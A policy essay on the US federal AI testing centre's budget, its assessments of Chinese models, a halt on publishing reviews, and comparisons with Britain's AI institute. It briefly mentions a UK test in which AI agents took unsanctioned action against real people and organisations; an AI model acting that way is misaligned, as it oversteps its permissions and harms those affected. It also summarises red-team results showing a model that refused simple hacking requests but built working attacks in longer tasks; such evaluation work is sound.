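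Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year budget for the Commerce Department. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the House committee's bill would give NIST around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. That figure evidently covers less of NIST's funding than ARI's did. NIST could spare the centre, but it would then have to take more from its other laboratories. The House would have to reconcile its bill with the Senate's, which totals $81.1 billion for all the agencies it covers, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

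A stopgap law extends current spending until 11 December, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections* reported. On 8 December, House appropriators proposed another stopgap, which would provide full-year money only for Congress and for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). If it passes, the centre will be funded at about last year's rate, and the next Congress will probably decide whether to give it more.

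### What the centre does with the money

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the centre's work. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented servers rather than using Z.ai's own API, and noted that tests run through the API might give different results. It checked its setup by reproducing two of the company's published scores.

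Z.ai had claimed that its model, GLM-5.2, ranked between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, the centre's private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was narrower on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker at software engineering than even the older Opus 4.6. This result supports the argument for paying once for a good private test.

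The results of the safeguard tests were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused during ten longer tasks that required building a working attack. An office that ran only the first test would have thought the safeguards fairly good. In any case, people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

The centre disclosed that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. It also found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. The centre may therefore understate some models' abilities, but readers of the assessment can see where that might have happened.

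The centre can also work fast. With UK AISI, it published an assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, and a few days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making it downloadable. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. According to NIST, the two centres concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack. Even so, security staff at a hospital, for example, could have used the warning before criminals had their own copies of the model.

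Besides assessments, the centre writes guidance that any state can use for free. NIST lists publications on the statistics of model testing, on monitoring AI after its release, and on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Its draft guidance on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate models before purchase.

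#### Access to American models

In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer's sources said in July, however, that the centre was still testing frontier models.

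This access was useful when the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. To compare it with the best American models, the centre tested versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that lacked the public versions' outer layer of safeguards. No state is known to have had such access. Advocates of a federal tester were right that a small national office could attract capable people and persuade developers to cooperate, even on $10 million a year.

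### The publishing halt

On 9 June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal's story relied on unnamed sources. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

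The same story says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. Whatever the reported order's exact terms, it did not stop the centre from publishing on Chinese models. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, after the order. NIST also lists the new guidance on incidents and uplift, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

American models now appear in the centre's published work mainly as a standard of comparison. The report on GLM-5.2 names three of them and gives their scores on each test. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". A state official can learn from the GLM-5.2 report that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with safeguards off, but not how well the public version of an American model resists misuse by a determined criminal group.

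This gap may have begun before the June order. In late 2024, under its first name, the centre published pre-release tests of American models that it had run jointly with UK AISI. NIST's list appears to contain no full assessment of an American model since then, although the centre's official mission covers the capabilities of both American and foreign systems.

There are decent reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of what a model can do to a power company might help someone attack one. Developers also give the centre access voluntarily, and a company that expected a damaging public review might stop. But these reasons justify delaying a report or leaving out details more than withholding it altogether. UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it has published an account of one of its own tests in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

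#### Senator Budd's objection

In a letter dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to let the centre continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. Budd argued that open findings help researchers build on one another's work. He also thought the centre's reports on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

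Budd's second argument probably had a better chance of persuading this administration, and reports on Chinese models continued. His first argument applies equally to American models. It is also closer to what states need, since their hospitals and schools are more likely to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic than from Z.ai.

### What the June executive order assigns to others

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, prompted the pause. As Budd summarised it, the order tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. These agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers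 and researchers.

None of these agencies belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre still leads unclassified evaluations, and its mission still includes cybersecurity, so two federal bodies now judge the same skill. That could be useful, because the NSA knows about attacks that the centre's staff may not, and the centre has years of experience testing models and working with their developers. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two to work together. If they don't share results, the government will pay twice for many of the same tests.

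A more basic drawback for states is that few of their officials have the security clearance to read a classified assessment. Budd's summary mentions sharing with developers and researchers but not with states. Central testing was supposed to let everyone benefit from secret knowledge without needing access to it. That works only if the testers produce an unclassified version of their conclusions, even one as short as "this model can do what a skilled criminal can do".

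The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was more critical in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). It argued that cuts to federal agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

### The Mythos and Fable decisions

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The controls also covered Mythos 5, a model with more restricted access. A national testing centre exists to inform this kind of decision, and the centre's own department formally made this one.

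Transformer found that the centre was only "peripherally involved". Chris Fall, then its director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it themselves a few days before it went offline. But the decision came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions, and none of them worked at the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. When the White House later wanted the models back on the market, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic.

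The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and the centre again had only a small part.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the centre's advice was good, because the administration has not published the centre's tests, which may have supported the controls or suggested that they were unnecessary. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models could turn to open-weight Chinese ones, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* suggested that the restrictions made those models more attractive. Five weeks later, the centre's July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. By that measure, the controls denied foreign hackers a capability they could not download elsewhere, at least for a while. Officials would have had a better basis for their decision if they had seen such figures before making it.

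More money would not have solved this problem, because the centre had already tested the model and nobody with power over the decision had to take account of the results. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor the developers are legally required to listen to the centre.

### The comparison with Britain

Transformer compared the developers' reports, usually called system cards, on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. In these reports, the developers credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but do not credit the American centre with finding any.

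The count is suggestive, but developers write their own system cards. A company may mention a foreign institute's findings because the institute plans to publish them anyway, and leave out findings that the American government considers sensitive. The two centres also have an agreement to share research and testing, so American work may have contributed to some British discoveries. Still, if the American centre had found many flaws that were safe to publish, at least one would probably have appeared in the three models' system cards.

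UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, so the federal centre's lack of legal authority cannot by itself explain why it seems less effective. UK AISI has far more staff and money, and better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. British ministers have no more legal duty than American ones to follow an evaluator's advice, but British evaluators are apparently much more likely to be present when decisions are made.

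### Directors and reporting lines

The American centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer called him highly respected and said that people partly attributed his removal to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director, so a unit with national security duties shares its leader with several large laboratories.

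Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or have friends who do. If a new director can lose the job within a week because of a former employer, others with the same background will hesitate to apply, and those who join may avoid findings that could make them look partisan.

In October the centre's position changed again. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), and that month he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarised in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials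 to move to White House*, 2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

#### More influence or less independence

The move could give the centre some of the influence it lacked in June. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to decision-makers. Officials working beside Kratsios and Cairncross would presumably hear about the next case like Fable before a decision was made, and could explain test results in person. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought the centre might also gain prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios has said publicly that it needs more.

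Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An administration that disliked a developer might also want that developer's model to look more dangerous than a competitor's, and the removal of Burns suggests that such dislike already affects the centre. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving model evaluation to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

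But keeping the centre inside the Commerce Department had not protected it. The White House removed Burns, and administration officials reportedly stopped the reports, before anyone had announced a move. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, according to The Information. The autumn arrangement may therefore mostly formalise control the White House already had.

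So far, more of the evidence supports the pessimistic view. The centre has lost two directors and, apparently, its freedom to publish on American models, and its appropriation is still $10 million. Congress has passed no full-year budget for the department, so it is too early to expect much of the promised money. A better early sign than funding would be the centre publishing an assessment unwelcome to an American developer the administration favours. The centre could also ask for a written rule about who may change its findings, like the one Apollo Research has with OpenAI.

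### What a new law would and would not fix

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder for the executive branch to rename, move or close the centre, and might reassure people who hesitate to leave a well-paid job for an office that could be closed. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that with $20 million a year, the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

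The bill would not make anyone follow the centre's advice. It would require a study of whether the centre should have more powers and money, and whether it should leave NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some members of the House have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth, which could conflict with telling a large American company that its product is dangerous. The Energy Department might suit the centre better because it has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would take time, and staff might leave during it.

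The draft Great American AI Act would make the centre a regulator. But with $10 million, the centre would struggle to check the work of the auditors it licensed, so it would need more money to carry out its new role.

Withheld results are a separate problem and the cheapest to solve, because the administration could release summaries of past tests without a new law or a larger budget. If it considered some summaries too sensitive to publish, it could send confidential versions to state officials able to protect them. NIST's description of the centre's mission lists five federal departments, offices or groups of agencies that the centre should coordinate evaluations with, but no state bodies.

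The Associated Press compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. States can look up those results instead of running their own crash laboratories. Advocates of central testing promise a similar saving for AI, but it depends on the federal government publishing its results. A state that wants to know whether a model could help a gang hack its hospitals can read the federal assessment of Kimi K3. For the American models those hospitals are more likely to face, the state has to rely on the developer, look for a British result, or pay for a test that the federal government may already have run.
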